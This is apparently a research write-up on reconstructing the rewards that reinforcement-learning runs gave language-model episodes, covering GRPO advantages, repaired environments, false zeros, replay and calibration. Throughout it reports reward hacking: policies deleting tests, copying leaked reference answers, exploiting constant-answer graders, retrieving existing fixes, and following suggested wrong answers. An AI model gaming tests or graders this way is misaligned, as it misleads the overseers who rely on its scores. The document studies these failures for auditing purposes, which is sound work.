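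They tested this by training a small Qwen model on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each prompt suggested an answer, and the reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. When the suggestions were right 75 or 90 percent of the time, two of the three runs in each condition ended with a model that followed almost every wrong suggestion. When they were right 10 or 25 percent of the time, wrong suggestions had almost no effect by the end. An uplift audit of the first group would probably have found, correctly, that answers agreeing with the suggestion earned higher rewards, even though the reward code never checked for agreement.

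The goblin audit therefore supports the claim that the Nerdy signal made the words more common, but not the stronger claim that the grader scored the words themselves. The weaker claim is enough to decide which signal to remove, but anyone who wants to repair the grader and keep it needs the stronger one. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a more general framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common.

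The audit also can't explain every mention of goblins. Mentions without the Nerdy prompt rose by nearly the same proportion during training as mentions with it, which OpenAI attributes to transfer. Outputs from reinforcement learning can also become examples for later imitation training, and OpenAI found many mentions of goblins in the examples it used for GPT-5.5. Imitation training has no reward, so even a complete reward history would not show what the model learned from those examples.

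None of this would have worked with totals alone. Suppose answers with goblins score 0.30 higher on the Nerdy signal, which has a weight of 0.1 in the total, and that the signal and the total each have a standard deviation of 0.5 across answers. The difference in the Nerdy signal reaches two standard errors with about 22 pairs of answers. The difference in the total is only 0.03, so reaching the same threshold takes about 2,200 pairs. Even then, the investigator would know only that answers with goblins earned more, not which signal was responsible.

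The weights are just as necessary. If the same answers scored 0.05 lower on a clarity signal with a weight of 0.6, the two effects would cancel, and the combined reward would not favour goblins. An uplift in one component is therefore only a possible cause, and we need the weighted sum to tell whether it had any effect.

### From reward to advantage

Some training code caps or rescales the combined reward before comparing rewards within the group. A cap of 1 makes totals of 1.1 and 1.4 equal, and no later step restores the difference. Some code also normalises each reward model's score using running statistics, which can shift and rescale the total by amounts that change during training.

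GRPO then subtracts the group's average reward $\bar r$, as in the leap-year example, and divides by the standard deviation $s$ of the group's $G$ rewards:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{s}, \qquad s = \sqrt{\frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G}(r_j - \bar r)^2}$$

Shifting all the rewards, or multiplying them all by a positive number, leaves these advantages unchanged. To see why, replace each $r_i$ with $a r_i + b$, where $a > 0$. The average becomes $a\bar r + b$, so each difference from the average becomes $a(r_i - \bar r)$ and the standard deviation becomes $as$. The advantage is then

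$$\frac{a(r_i - \bar r)}{as} = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{s} = A_i$$

*MO-GRPO* (2025) gives essentially the same proof, and *ViRA* (2026) points out that $a$ and $b$ can differ from group to group. An investigator who has lost the running averages can therefore still recover the advantages if the code used the same averages for the whole group. Code usually adds a tiny constant to $s$ to avoid dividing by zero, so the result is inexact when the rewards in a group are almost identical.

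The proof applies to the total score, not to its component scores. Suppose one episode scores 1 for passing its tests and 0 for clarity, while another scores 0 for failing its tests and 0.8 for clarity. With equal weights, the first leads by 1 to 0.8. Doubling only the clarity scores puts the second ahead by 1.6 to 1. *MO-GRPO* proves that such reversals are possible when two components rank two answers differently.

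Some methods subtract the average but skip the division. Liu and colleagues name Dr. GRPO and DeepSeek-V3.2 as examples, and Agnihotri and Kapoor do this too so that their reward keeps its own scale. Under these methods, a shift in the rewards still cancels, but a change of scale doesn't. If one group's scale is unknown, the direction of its contribution to the update is still known. *CorrGRPO* (2026) shows that this isn't true of the whole update, because rescaling some groups changes their influence relative to the others.

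The top row of this table shows the result of the calculation for four episodes, one of which succeeds. The bottom row shows the result if one of the three zeros was a mistake and someone corrects it.

| Rewards | Average | Standard deviation | Advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.25 | 0.433 | +1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 |
| 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0.50 | 0.500 | +1, +1, −1, −1 |

Correcting one reward changes all four advantages. The corrected episode goes from −0.58 to +1. The episode already scored as a success loses 42 percent of its advantage, and the policy is pushed more strongly away from the two real failures. If the faulty zero was in place during training, the top row shows the advantages that the update used.

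*Dual-Channel Robust Group-Relative Policy Optimization via Advantage and Sequence-Weight Estimation* (2026) proves that no advantage in a group of $G$ episodes can exceed $\sqrt{G-1}$, which is 1.73 for four episodes. A lone success in a group gets this maximum.

Some implementations, including the examples in *GDPO*, divide by $G-1$ instead of $G$ in the standard deviation, which changes the top row to +1.5 for the success and −0.5 for each of the three failures. This rescales all groups of the same size by the same factor. A missing episode causes a more serious error. If one of the three failures is absent from storage, the remaining rewards of 1, 0 and 0 appear to give +1.41 for the success and −0.71 for each failure.

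In some runs the reward itself depends on the group, so re-scoring one answer requires the group's other episodes even before this step. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) studies examples such as a bonus for diverse answers.

### Small components that decide the update

Dividing by the standard deviation can let a negligible component determine the entire update. *ViRA* describes a group in which every reward is equal except one, which is slightly lower. Suppose all twelve answers in a group are correct and one of them loses 0.001 for length. Its advantage is $-\sqrt{11}$, or −3.32, and would be the same if the penalty were a millionth. By comparison, a wrong answer gets only −1 when half the answers in its group are correct. An investigator who ignored the length penalty because of its tiny weight would miss the only source of training signal in that group.

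Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, observed a severe case. The agents in this study did household tasks in a text simulator, earning 10 for success and 0 for failure. A small extra term, with weight $\lambda$, rewarded them for predicting what they would observe next. In groups where every episode failed, most of the variation came from this term, and the division cancelled its weight:

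$$\frac{\lambda s_i - \lambda \bar s}{\lambda \sigma_s} = \frac{s_i - \bar s}{\sigma_s}$$

Here $s_i$ is the prediction score and $\sigma_s$ is its standard deviation. Wang tried weights of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1. The largest advantages were between 7 and 9 in all three runs, and every agent ended up completing at most 1 percent of its tasks. Removing only the division by the standard deviation restored the success rate to that of agents trained without the extra term.

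Wang logged only batch averages, and a penalty for invalid actions was about as large as the prediction term, so the log couldn't show how much of the variation came from each. Wang attributes the collapse to the prediction term because agents trained with the penalty alone never collapsed. The argument is sound, but it required extra training runs. Logging both terms for each sample would have measured each term's share of the variation directly.

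The size of the advantages also showed which samples the code had compared. If Wang's code had compared groups of four episodes, it could not have produced an advantage above 1.5. It had instead pooled about 200 individual steps, for which the limit is about 14. In any log, an advantage too large for the supposed group size means that the code compared something other than whole episodes.

Liu and colleagues designed *GDPO* to keep the components distinct. It normalises each one within the group, adds the results, and then normalises again across the batch. The combined reward is no longer enough to recompute the advantage. Suppose each of four episodes passes exactly one of three equally weighted checks:

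| Episode | Check 1 | Check 2 | Check 3 | Total | GRPO advantage | GDPO, before the batch step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| N | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | +0.15 |
| P | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | +0.15 |
| Q | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −0.15 |
| S | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −0.15 |

The equal totals give no learning signal under GRPO, while GDPO pushes the policy towards the checks that fewer episodes passed. Liu and colleagues make the same point with two checks and three episodes, but their example fails with equal weights because the two normalised scores cancel exactly. They report better training with GDPO on tool use, mathematics and code. Verma found that normalising each component separately made a search agent worse because it reduced the influence of correctness. An investigator may meet either method, so they have to check which one the run used.

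### High rewards that reinforced nothing

A group with equal rewards contributes no reward-driven update, even if every episode in it got full marks.

It matters most for behaviour that has become common. Suppose deleting the test always earns 1 and honest attempts earn 0. In a group of 16, the advantage of each test-deleting episode depends on how many there are:

| Episodes that delete the test | Advantage of each |
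|---|---|
| 1 of 16 | +3.87 |
| 4 of 16 | +1.73 |
| 8 of 16 | +1.00 |
| 15 of 16 | +0.26 |
| 16 of 16 | 0 |

Training reinforces the behaviour most strongly when it is rare and stops reinforcing it once it is universal. An investigator who samples transcripts only from the end of the run would find that the policy always deletes tests and gets full marks. But none of those rewards changed the policy, which had already learned the behaviour from earlier groups.

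An update can still happen when all the advantages are zero. Many methods include a divergence penalty, which pulls the policy back towards a reference model. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Data Membership in Reinforcement Learning With Verifiable Rewards*, write the coefficient that scales the update for one token as

$$m = A + \beta\left(\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}}{\pi} - 1\right)$$

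where $\pi$ and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ are the token's probabilities under the policy and the reference model. If training has halved a token's probability, the ratio is 2 and the second term equals $\beta$. Agnihotri and Kapoor set $\beta$ to 0.001, so this pull would be a thousandth of the push from an advantage of 1. In a group with equal rewards, it is the whole update.

Other developers, including Ackermann and colleagues, subtract the penalty from the reward. Episodes with equal scores then have slightly different rewards, and methods that divide by the group's standard deviation can turn those differences into large advantages. The investigator has to know where the code applied the penalty and whether the logged reward already includes it.

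Filters remove some groups entirely. DAPO, a widely used variant of GRPO, discards prompts whose answers are all right or all wrong. It would discard the twelve correct answers above, so the length penalty would have no effect. A filter that discards only groups with equal combined rewards would keep them, and one answer would get an advantage of −3.32. The scores are the same in both cases, so you need the filter's rule or its log to determine which happened.

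Even in a group that survives the filter, the advantage applies to only part of the transcript. The policy didn't write its tools' output, so training code normally masks those tokens, giving them no weight in the update. A high reward therefore doesn't reinforce a goblin that appears in a file the policy opened. Standard GRPO also divides each episode's contribution by the episode's length. With equal advantages, a token in a 10,000-token answer gets a hundredth of the weight of a token in a 100-token answer. Agnihotri and Kapoor's version omits this division.

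The cap on each token's change in probability can stop a token from contributing to the update. With the usual limit of 20 percent, a token in an episode with a positive advantage stops contributing once its probability exceeds 1.2 times its value when the policy wrote the episode. The ratio of the two probabilities starts at 1 for a fresh episode. If the episode waited in a queue while the policy changed, some tokens may already be over the limit when the trainer first uses the episode.

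*CorrGRPO* notes that the size of the advantage doesn't affect which tokens reach the cap. The sign does affect this, because the limit on increases applies to positive advantages and the limit on decreases to negative ones. An investigator who has the sign, the token probabilities from both policies, and the mask can therefore work out for which tokens the advantage still contributed to the update. If only the group's rewards survive, the investigator can report the advantage but can't say that the episode changed the policy.

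## Environments and tests that were repaired after the episode

An investigator who knows every weight, gate and filter still needs the component scores, and a test score depends on the environment the tests ran in. Engineers repair environments during and after a training run, so rerunning the tests later may give an old episode a different score.

### Two scores for one episode

Both scores are useful. The score as trained is the historical reward and shows what training rewarded, and the repaired score shows the reward the episode would have received if the environment had worked.

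| As trained | As repaired | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| High | High | Training rewarded good work |
| High | Low | Training rewarded work that exploited a fault or slipped past a weak test |
| Low | High | Training treated good work as a failure |
| Low | Low | The policy failed |

Episode A from the leap-year group received a score of 1.00 in training but a low score when regraded after the repair. Either score alone is misleading. An investigator who saw only the 1.00 might mistake the patch for an honest success.

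A gap between the two scores doesn't show how far the fault changed the policy. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) compares models trained on the same programming tasks with either about three or about a hundred tests per task. When the smaller set accepts a wrong program, it does so every time, so its errors don't average out. Even so, *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of grader errors, reports that the smaller set raised the training reward by 8.37 points while accuracy on held-out tasks differed by only 0.20.

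### What the Avalon-M1 audits found

The Avalon-M1 run, published in November 2026, is an unusually well-documented case. Zarov and colleagues audited it regularly, covering between 10,000 and 100,000 sessions across its 147 environments each time. For each session, they extracted a record of every tool result, every error and the reason the session ended. They searched these records for impossible events (such as two final results in one session), crashes, signs that the policy had reached the grader or the reference answer, and clusters of sessions with exactly the same score. They also used the recorded edits to rebuild the graded work of the three best sessions in each environment and checked what it really did.

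The run's 305 fixes reached 114 environment repositories. Some repositories count in several rows of this table.

| Fault | Repositories fixed |
|---|---|
| Reference answers or hidden test names reached the policy | 60 |
| Crashes, stalls and memory limits ended sessions | 49 |
| The grader was wrong or the task was broken | 34 |
| Checks blocked honest work, or good results never reached the policy | 23 |
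| A constant answer earned much of the score | 16 |
| A language-model grader failed to return a usable verdict | 11 |

Leaked reference answers, the most widespread fault, are hard to correct for when rescoring an episode with the repaired grader. They usually reached the policy through feedback, tool results or error messages, and the repair removed them from that text. The repaired grader still gives a copied answer full marks because the answer is correct. The investigator therefore has to search the transcript for signs that the policy used the leak, and then decide whether to give the episode 0 or mark it as unscorable.

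When engineers closed one leak, another often took its place. After they removed later versions of the code from one environment's repositories, 24 of 66 sessions in one audit got the fix from the internet. Those sessions scored 0.58 on average, against 0.05 for the others. A reward history may therefore need several entries for what looks like a single fault.

A program that gives the same answer for every input can score well when most test cases have the same expected result. In an environment for building a WebAssembly interpreter, a program that reported an error for every input got 75 percent of the best honest score, and 53 of 225 sessions ended at exactly that score. In a graphics environment, failure was the expected result in 93 percent of the visible cases of one type. The three best sessions scored between 0.71 and 0.76, with about 80 percent of that coming from a constant answer,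 while the best honest program scored 0.37.

One of the repairs gives credit only for telling valid cases from invalid ones:

$$\text{credit} = (\text{share of valid cases accepted}) + (\text{share of invalid cases rejected}) - 1$$

Under the repaired rule, a program that always answers "failure" accepts no valid cases and rejects all the invalid ones, so it earns $0 + 1 - 1 = 0$. Random guessing also earns about 0. This repair can reverse the ranking of two episodes. If 93 percent of cases are invalid, the program that always answers "failure" gets 93 percent of them right, while an honest program that accepts 60 percent of the valid cases and rejects 80 percent of the invalid ones gets only 79 percent right. The repaired rule gives the honest program the higher reward, 0.4 compared with 0.

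Causes of misgrading included swapped arguments, wrong units, wrong reference answers and tasks that nobody could pass. Such faults are also common elsewhere. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 percent of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a widely used coding benchmark, are broken. *LEGO-RL* (2026) reports that in 2.5 percent of cases the grader applied the reference solution, so the reward did not depend on the policy's work.

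A repair can also be wrong. Zarov and colleagues found that some of their new checks blocked honest programs. In another environment, engineers had already tried grading programs on altered inputs to catch those that merely stored the expected answers. One session's stored answers still matched all 518 altered inputs and scored 1,247, against 289 for the best honest program. Stronger alterations raised the failure rate of those stored answers from 0 to 98.6 percent. The same episode would therefore score very differently after the earlier repair than after the later one, so a repaired score always needs to be reported with the version of the repair. *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* (2026) reports that a single check by a language model found more defects than fixed rules did, but also made more false repairs.

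### False zeros

A fault in the environment or grader can produce false zeros, which training treats as real failures, and these can affect a whole run. Verma advises anyone whose first run shows a flat reward to check whether the reward function is extracting an answer at all, because it may return 0 without raising an error when it can't parse the format.

If false zeros strike at random, they mostly slow learning down. Let $q$ be the share of episodes that deserve a reward of 1 and $f$ the chance that a fault turns such a reward into 0. The average reward is then

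$$\bar r = (1-f)\,q$$

The same $f$ applies to every behaviour, so the better behaviour still receives more reward. Gupta and Joshi's survey supports this for random errors in general, although such errors can lower final accuracy when the training budget is fixed.

False zeros are often not random. In the leap-year environment, suppose the policy succeeds 80 percent of the time when it runs the full test suite before finishing, and 60 percent of the time when it doesn't. Running the suite uses a lot of memory, and on a crowded machine the environment crashes in 40 percent of those episodes.

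| Behaviour | Deserved average | Average with random false zeros, 40% | Average with crashes only when the suite runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs the full suite | 0.80 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| Skips it | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.60 |

With random faults, running the suite still earns more reward than skipping it. When the crashes depend on the behaviour, skipping the suite earns more, and training teaches the policy not to check its work. This happens once more than a quarter of the episodes that run the suite crash, since $0.8 \times 0.75 = 0.6$. Collecting more episodes strengthens the effect, because the error is always in the same direction. Zarov and colleagues warn that false zeros in their run correlated with behaviour and so biased learning.

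Policies learn to avoid false zeros. Gupta and Joshi describe a controlled experiment in which the checker rejected correct answers written in English, and the policy started answering in Chinese. An investigator who re-scored those episodes with a repaired checker would not see why the policy switched languages.

An environment that fails intermittently can do more damage than one that always fails. When a fault gives only some episodes in a group a reward of 0, training pushes the policy away from whatever those episodes contained, whereas the policy learns nothing from a group in which every episode gets 0.

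Several developers now remove such episodes before they compute advantages. *iCoder-27B* (2026) describes the fault it was fixing: "Infrastructure failure was being learned as policy failure". *ClawGym II* (2026) discards episodes with explicit sandbox errors. The order matters to an investigator because, if the code computes advantages before it removes the faulty episode, the false zero still affects the rest of the group.

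Deciding what caused a crash is harder. *Explore More, Drift Less* (2026) trains an agent that writes and runs code in AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps. An episode counts as a failure if the policy wrote an endless loop, but is dropped if the server killed its process because another episode had used up the memory. The server software uses rules of thumb to tell these cases apart. If it mistakes a crash caused by the policy for a server fault, the group loses a real failure and its results look better than they were.

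Such faults can have a large effect. Similar AppWorld runs levelled off at a score of about 47 before this system was introduced, and comparable runs reached 73 to 74 afterwards. The gain may have come from fewer false zeros or from fewer lost episodes, but the developers didn't log how many episodes they excluded at each step, so we can't separate the two.

### Replaying an episode in its old environment

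When the historical reward is missing but the old environment survives, the investigator can try to run the original grading again. This takes five steps:

1. Restore the container image, tests, data and packages that the grading process was using, according to the reward history. The image alone isn't enough if the environment downloads packages when it starts. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Rollout Replay*, fix every package version in a private mirror and replay recorded network responses, so that later changes on the internet have no effect.
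2. Check the restored environment before using it. The original tests should fail on the unrepaired code and pass on the reference solution, unless the records show that they behaved differently at the time. The recorded tool calls should also give their recorded results. *Trace2Eval* (2026) uses this comparison to correct rebuilt environments over several rounds.
3. Rebuild the work that the grader received. For a code repair, this may only mean applying the episode's recorded edits to a fresh copy of the repository.
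4. Run the old grader in isolation, without access to the live internet, other episodes or current logs. The policy's old code is untrusted, and today's packages could change the result.
5. Repeat the grading, and compare the results with any rewards that survive from the same environment and period.

The second step catches faults that have little to do with the policy. *Train What You Deploy* (2026) tested 14,601 task environments before training and found 6.9 percent of them invalid, most because they failed the check of their own starting state. A test program can also return a successful exit code without running the intended tests. The pipeline in the *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) accepts an environment only if it collects more than 90 percent of the expected tests and gives the same results on repeated runs. Even one missing test could change the reward in a replay.

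Matching tool results are good evidence that the environment hasn't changed, but they wouldn't reveal a change to a file or service that the grader uses and the policy never touched.

Rebuilding the work from edits can also miss things that affected the reward. *Train What You Deploy* applies the policy's changes to a second, freshly created sandbox and grades them there, so the edits include everything the policy did that could affect the reward. Other systems grade in the sandbox where the policy worked, so an installed package, a running service or a leftover temporary file could affect the reward without appearing in the edits. For those systems, the investigator has to restore a snapshot of the whole sandbox or repeat every recorded action from the start. *Travel Back To Move Forward* (2026) uses both methods, and notes that repeating actions works only if each action always has the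 same effect and any outside services can return to their earlier state. *Occamy-1.0* (2026) accepts a restored state only when its fingerprints match the recorded ones.

### Flaky tests

A flaky test passes on some runs and fails on others even when the code hasn't changed. *AgentAssay* (2026) cites research that attributes between 2 and 16 percent of test failures in large software projects to flakiness. Common causes include random seeds, the order in which tests run, and time zones.

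Li and colleagues ran the reference solution to each candidate task three times, with different seeds and test orders, and kept the task only if every test gave the same result each time. This removed 6.8 percent of the tasks from one collection and 9.4 percent from another. Three runs catch the worst cases but miss many milder ones. If a test fails with probability $p$, all three runs agree with probability

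$$p^3 + (1-p)^3$$

A test that fails 10 percent of the time has a 73 percent chance of passing three runs in a row. An investigator needs 29 runs to have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one failure. The runs should also use the policy's own patch, because a test that is stable on the reference solution can be flaky on code that, for example, returns results in no fixed order.

When the repeated runs disagree, the pass rate gives only an estimate of the historical reward, as with a language-model grader.

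### What resists replay

Some conditions are hard to restore even with the right image and data.

| Condition | Why replay can fail | What may still help |
|---|---|---|
| Live websites | The page has changed or disappeared | Responses saved during the episode |
| Clocks | A test or deadline depends on the time | Timestamps, and a clock set to the original date |
| Hardware timing | A speed test gives different results on another machine | The original type of machine, and many runs |
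| Load | Other episodes used up the memory or delayed a reply | Crash, memory and queue logs from the time |
| Several agents at once | The result depends on who wrote to a shared file first | An event log that preserves the order |

Faults caused by load are the most misleading. If an episode scored 0 because another episode exhausted the machine's memory, it will probably run normally and score 1 when replayed on an idle machine. The 1 is good evidence that the original 0 was wrong, but the policy still received 0 during training, so the investigator should not report the 1 as the historical reward. The investigator has to get the 0 from the logs because the replay can't reproduce it.

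Developers can remove some of these problems in advance. Zarov and colleagues gave their agents a deadline, but the same work would take longer on a busy cluster. They therefore calculated elapsed time from a fixed model of how long each operation takes, so that unrelated traffic didn't affect how much an agent could do before the deadline. *NetForge RL* (2026), a simulator for cyber defence, goes further. All its randomness comes from a recorded seed and its timestamps never use the real clock, so an episode replays exactly, rewards included. Exact replay is much easier to achieve in a simulator than with an agent that browses the web.

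### Replaying actions is different from sampling the policy again

A replay repeats the recorded actions. Rerunning the same policy on the same task produces a new episode with its own actions and reward, so it provides little evidence of what a particular earlier episode earned.

In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus collected 60,000 attempts by three models at a set of software repair tasks. The share of tasks solved varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on the run, with a standard deviation above 1.5 points even at temperature 0. Restoring a saved snapshot doesn't remove this variation if the policy then chooses new actions. According to *Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter* (2026), restoring a snapshot and drawing new random numbers recovers only the distribution of what could have happened next.

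Rescoring old episodes can give a very different result from rerunning the model in a repaired environment. Cursor, a company that makes a coding tool, audited Opus 4.8 Max on SWE-Bench Pro and found that 63 percent of the model's successful solutions had retrieved an existing fix instead of working one out. When Cursor closed off the code history and restricted internet access, the model's score fell from 87.1 to 73.0 percent. Rescoring the old episodes with 0 for every solution that retrieved a fix would have lowered the score to about 32 percent ($0.37 \times 87.1$). The model could evidently solve many of those tasks when it couldn't retrieve the fix.

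Cursor was evaluating finished models, but the same distinction applies to training. The 73.0 percent measures what the model can do in a repaired environment. Determining how often training rewarded copying requires the episodes from before the repair.

### The reward with the wrong sign

Relying on repaired code was already dangerous before coding agents existed. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler and colleagues trained a model to continue stories in a positive tone. A reward model scored each continuation, and a penalty kept the text close to natural language. While reorganising the code, someone accidentally reversed the sign of the reward.

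Reversing the sign of the reward would normally have produced gibberish, because it would also have rewarded the model for moving away from natural language. But the same bug also reversed the sign of the penalty, so the penalty still worked. If $r$ is the reward model's score and $k$ the weighted penalty, the intended reward was $r - k$ and training in effect maximised $-r - k$. The model therefore learned to write fluent text that people would rate as low as possible. The human raters had instructions to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, and the model soon wrote nothing else, even when the opening was innocent. The researchers were asleep and noticed only when training had finished.

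For example, the repaired code gives −3.5 to an explicit continuation with a score of −3 and a penalty of 0.5, which suggests that training strongly discouraged it. During training, it in effect earned $3 - 0.5 = 2.5$. Reversing the sign of the repaired total gives 3.5, which is also wrong, so the investigator needs the score, the penalty and the faulty code to recover the reward.

The human ratings were correct throughout, so no one could have worked out the reward from them. The purpose of the code change would not have raised suspicion either, because reorganising code should not change its results. A history that lists only deliberate changes to the reward would omit this accidental one.

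### Adding a score without replacing the old one

Overwriting the stored rewards with corrected ones, as a careful engineer may want to do after finding a fault like this, destroys the evidence. If someone had done this to the 2019 run, the file would show high rewards for cheerful stories and low ones for explicit text, and nothing in it would explain the model's behavior. A later investigator would also grade those values as recorded, although no update had used them.

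The safer method is to leave the original score alone and store the new one beside it, with a label. For episode A, the two entries would be:

| Label | Score | Environment and grader | Computed | Used by the optimiser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As trained | 1.00 | Before the test-editing fix | During training | Yes |
| As repaired | 0 | After the test-editing fix | Two months later | No |

A false zero should also stay in the record as 0, with a note about the fault. Replacing it with a blank would suggest that the episode never entered the update. If developers later train on the repaired score, that score also becomes a historical reward, as happens with relabelled experience.

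## Estimating missing rewards and testing the reconstruction

If the log has no reward for an episode and nobody can rerun the original grader or environment, the investigator has to estimate the reward from other evidence, such as the scores of other episodes, a later grader or the trained policy itself. Producing an estimate takes much less work than finding out how wrong it could be.

### Calibrating a later grader

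Suppose a language-model grader scored every episode from 0 to 1, and the provider has since withdrawn it. Among the episodes in which the policy deleted a test, the old scores remain for a random 150, and only transcripts remain for another 10,000. The investigator sets aside 50 of the scored episodes for testing, then runs a newer grader on the other 100 and on the 10,000 unscored episodes. On those 100, the old scores are 0.08 higher on average, and the differences have a standard deviation $\sigma$ of 0.15. The newer grader's average for the 10,000 episodes is 0.62, so the investigator adds 0.08 and estimates that the old grader's average was 0.70.

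The size of the error depends on the target. With $n$ logged episodes and $m$ unlogged ones, the standard errors are

$$\text{one episode: } \sigma\sqrt{1+\tfrac{1}{n}} \qquad\qquad \text{average of } m\text{: } \sigma\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{m}+\tfrac{1}{n}}$$

These are 0.15 for one episode and 0.015 for the average, which give 95 percent ranges of about ±0.30 and ±0.03. Scoring a million transcripts instead of 10,000 would barely make the average more precise, because most of its error comes from having only 100 logged scores.

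Sunkavalli found a similar pattern when calibrating graders to human scores on the Portuguese essays. Without calibration, the typical error was 191 points out of 1,000. Correcting for the average difference on 10 human-scored essays cut it to 167, and using 100 essays cut it only to 160. Fitting a straight line instead of a constant gave 154. A more flexible method, which matched the whole distribution of scores, did worse at 178 because it overfitted the small sample. Although individual scores stayed unreliable, averages were reliable after calibration. Calibrating each version on 100 essays removed the false 133-point drop between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6, with a typical remaining error of about 7 points.

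Adding the same correction to every reward in a group leaves the advantages within that group unchanged. The calibration episodes must include the behaviour being studied. A correction fitted only to patches that leave the tests in place would be wrong for patches that delete them if only the newer grader penalises deletion.

### Logs that kept only some episodes

The calculation above works because the log was a random sample. Developers short of storage often keep the episodes they expect to debug instead.

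Suppose the code logged every failure but only one pass in 100, and the log contains 300 failures and 7 passes. The pass rate in the log is about 2 percent. But each logged pass stands for about 100, so there were about 700 passes and the real rate was near 70 percent. With only seven logged passes, this estimate is uncertain, and the real rate could be anywhere from about 50 to 80 percent.

If the code logged only failures, there are no logged passes to reweight. But if the log of failures is complete, any episode missing from it must have passed. Before inferring a pass, the investigator has to rule out other reasons for the missing record, such as a crashed logging process.

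A log of top scores causes a less obvious error. Suppose the answers' usual scores vary with a standard deviation of 1 point out of ten, and each grading adds random noise of 0.6 points. The highest logged scores include more lucky draws than unlucky ones. If an answer scored 2 points above average, the same grader would on average put it only

$$2 \times \frac{1^2}{1^2 + 0.6^2} = 1.47$$

points above average the second time. An investigator who saw this drop of 0.53 points might conclude that the old grader was more generous and add 0.53 to every unlogged score, although the grader never changed.

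This effect, regression to the mean, also complicated Sunkavalli's results. The graders scored the weakest fifth of the Portuguese essays 62 points above the human scores and the strongest fifth 216 points below. Sorting essays by a noisy human score would produce some of that pattern by itself. The English essays had two independent human ratings, so Sunkavalli sorted by one and measured the graders against the other. The pattern held on two of the four English essay sets, disappeared on the third and reversed on the fourth. If some answers were graded twice during training, an investigator can use the same method, selecting episodes by one score and calibrating on the other.

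When scores survive from only one period, the calibration covers just that period's grader version and kinds of answer. Most patches fail early in a run, so scores from those steps show little about how the two graders differ on good patches, even if the reward history confirms that the old grader never changed.

Random logs also leave the rewards of individual unlogged episodes uncertain, and they can miss rare behaviour. If 120 of 400 randomly logged test-deleting episodes earned a reward of 1, then training gave that reward to about 30 percent of such episodes, with a margin of error of about 5 percentage points. A particular unlogged episode of this kind then has about a 30 percent chance of having earned 1, and logging more of the other episodes wouldn't show which reward it earned. If the policy did something in only ten episodes of the whole run and the log kept a random 1 percent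 of episodes, there is about a 90 percent chance that the log contains none of the ten.

### Inferring the reward from the trained policy

If no scores survive, the trained policy's probabilities may still reveal something about the reward. Suppose training maximises the average reward minus a divergence penalty with coefficient $\beta$. For one prompt $x$, with possible answers $y$, the quantity to maximise is

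$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y|x)\left[r(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}\right]$$

where $\pi$ is the policy and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model. To find the best policy, define

$$\pi^*(y|x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Dividing by $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

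$$r(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi^*(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

Substituting this into $J$ leaves

$$J(\pi) = \beta\log Z(x) - \beta\sum_y \pi(y|x)\log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi^*(y|x)}$$

The last sum is the divergence of $\pi$ from $\pi^*$, which is never negative and equals zero only when the two are identical, so $\pi^*$ is the optimum. There, the reward equals $\beta$ times the log ratio of trained to reference probabilities, plus a term that depends only on the prompt.

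Nobody can compute $Z(x)$ directly, because it sums over every possible answer. But all the episodes in a group share a prompt, so $Z(x)$ cancels when we compare their rewards. Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1, and training made one answer four times as likely and another half as likely. The first answer's reward was then higher by $0.1 \times \log(4/0.5) = 0.21$. Comparing rewards across prompts would require $Z(x)$ for each prompt.

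The formula assumes that training reached the optimum and that one fixed reward applied throughout. Real runs rarely come close to either condition. With the $\beta$ of 0.001 that Agnihotri and Kapoor used, a reward difference of 1 would change the relative odds of two answers by a factor of $e^{1000}$ at the optimum. If training stopped after changing them by a factor of 1,000, the formula would give a reward difference of 0.007 instead of 1, because the log ratio would mostly reflect how long training went on.

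A reward that changes during training causes a different error. Suppose deleting tests is rewarded until a fix at step 400. A policy might learn to delete them and then unlearn it, ending with about the same probability of deleting them as the reference model. Judging by the formula, training would appear to have been neutral towards deletion, although it rewarded deletion for 400 steps. Developers may also replace the reference model during the run, and methods that divide by each group's standard deviation no longer maximise $J$. Because the policy uses the same weights for every prompt, an answer can also become more likely on prompts where it earned no reward, as mentions of goblins did outside the Nerdy prompt.

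*Beyond Imitation* (2025) shows how to recover a reward for every token from a model that learned only by copying example answers, without rewards. Recovering a reward from a model therefore doesn't prove that its training used one.

### Many rewards fit the same behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning means inferring a reward from behaviour. Its basic difficulty is that many rewards explain the same behaviour equally well. For example, adding any amount to the reward that depends only on the prompt leaves the best policy unchanged. Without a divergence penalty, a reward of zero for every answer makes all policies equally good, so it is consistent with any behaviour.

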